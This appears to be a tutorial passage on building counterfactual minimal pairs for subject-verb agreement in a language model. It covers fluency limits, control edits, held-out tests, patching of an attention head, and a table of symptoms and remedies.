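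Changing "The keys to the cabinet" to "The key to the cabinet" changes the subject's number, but it also changes whether the two nouns match in number, which a token count doesn't reveal. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) describes a well-known error in human speech, in which people often say "are" after "the key to the cabinets" because of the nearby plural noun. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that language models also do worse when such a noun comes between subject and verb. The test set therefore also needs pairs with "cabinets".

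The researcher allows one changed token and requires the model to favour the right verb by at least 1 logit on both prompts. To set the fluency limit, they measure cross-entropy on 300 ordinary five-token sentence openings. The average is 5.1 with a standard deviation of 0.9, so they set the limit two standard deviations above the average, at 6.9. The same procedure gives a limit of 7.2 for the second model.

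**Candidates.** Four routes each propose an edit. The last numerical column gives cross-entropy under the studied model, then under the second model.

| Text | Route | Edits | "are" minus "is" | Output change | Cross-entropy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | original | – | 2.4 | – | 5.0, 5.2 | – |
| The key to the cabinet | template | 1 | −3.6 | 6.0 | 4.9, 5.0 | keep |
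| The keys to this cabinet | infilling | 1 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 5.3, 5.4 | reject: output hardly changes |
| The lock on the old cabinet in the hall | language model | 6 | −4.5 | 6.9 | 4.3, 4.4 | reject: too many edits |
| The isn to the cabinet | gradient search | 1 | −4.4 | 6.8 | 8.1, 8.8 | reject: unnatural |

Ranking by output change alone would have put the kept edit third. The gradient search found "isn", the first part of "isn't", which probably favours "is" because of its spelling.

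**The second noun.** The next table gives the logit difference between "are" and "is" for all four combinations of the two nouns.

| Subject | "cabinet" | "cabinets" |
|---|---|---|
| "key" | −3.6 | −2.2 |
| "keys" | 2.4 | 3.8 |

Changing the subject shifts the preference by 6.0 logits in both columns, so a mismatch between the nouns has no separate effect here. If a mismatch favoured "is" by 1 logit, the shifts would have been 5.0 and 7.0. The second noun has its own effect of 1.4 logits, although grammatically it should have none.

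**Held-out pairs.** The researcher tests the edit on 192 new pairs with other nouns and prepositions, half with a singular second noun and half with a plural one. The model gets both prompts right in 180 pairs. Yao and colleagues report 94.8%, or 182 of 192, for the fully trained Pythia-1B, whose errors occurred where the second noun differed in number from the subject. Every pair contains one such prompt, so removing the pairs the model gets wrong limits the conclusion to those in which the second noun interferes least.

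The researcher then applies the target edit and three controls to the 180 remaining originals.

| Edit | Example | Average size of the output change |
|---|---|---|
| Change the subject's number | keys → key | 5.8 |
| Change the subject but not its number | keys → doors | 0.6 |
| Change the second noun's number | cabinet → cabinets | 1.4 |
| Put a random word at a random position | to → river | 1.2 |

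The target edit's effect is on average 5.2 logits larger than the same-number control's (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 5.4), so general sensitivity to wording can't explain the difference.

Three readers also describe the difference between the two texts in 40 of these pairs. They agree that only the grammatical number changed in 39 of the pairs. The exception is "The glass near the lamp" and "The glasses near the lamp", because "glasses" may mean spectacles. The researcher removes that pair and checks the remaining pairs for similar nouns.

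Suppose a patching experiment finds that restoring one attention head recovers 60% of the gap between the prompts, while restoring a random head recovers 1% on average. The researcher repeats the experiment with two neighbours on the frontier, each with two edited tokens. "A key to the cabinet" has an output change of 6.3 and a cross-entropy of 4.7, and "That key to the cabinet" has an output change of 6.6 and a cross-entropy of 5.4. Restoring the same head recovers 57% of the gap with the first and 55% with the second, so the finding doesn't depend on the one-token limit.

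On a held-out template with a relative clause, such as "The keys that opened the cabinet", the head recovers only 20%. The conclusion therefore can't cover agreement in general. The logit difference also compares only two verbs, and the most likely next word after "cabinet" may well be "door". The results license this sentence:

*In sentence openings like "The keys to the cabinet", where this model prefers the right verb for both the singular and the plural subject, changing the subject's number shifts its preference between "are" and "is" by about 5.8 logits, and restoring one attention head recovers about 60% of the shift.*

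### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Some pairs have shares restored far above 1 or below 0 | The gap between the clean and corrupted runs is close to zero | Set a minimum gap and report the raw logits |
| A control edit changes the output as much as the target edit | The model is sensitive to wording in general | Don't attribute the change to the variable, and try other ways of expressing it |
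| The effect shrinks on held-out pairs | The search selected an extreme case | Report the held-out effect |
| The alignment filter removes many pairs | The key words have different token counts | Use single-token words and read the removed pairs |
| The answer flips, but readers describe a different change | The edit uses another sense of a word or inserts the target word | Require several answers with the same meaning, and ban the target word |
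| The studied model finds a text natural, but the second model doesn't | The search exploited errors in the studied model's probabilities | Apply the fluency limit under both models |
| Patching finds little although the answer flips | Other components compensate, or several have to change together | Patch in both directions, and patch groups of components |
| The circuit fails on a new template | The model uses a different mechanism or cue there | Analyse each template separately and narrow the claim |
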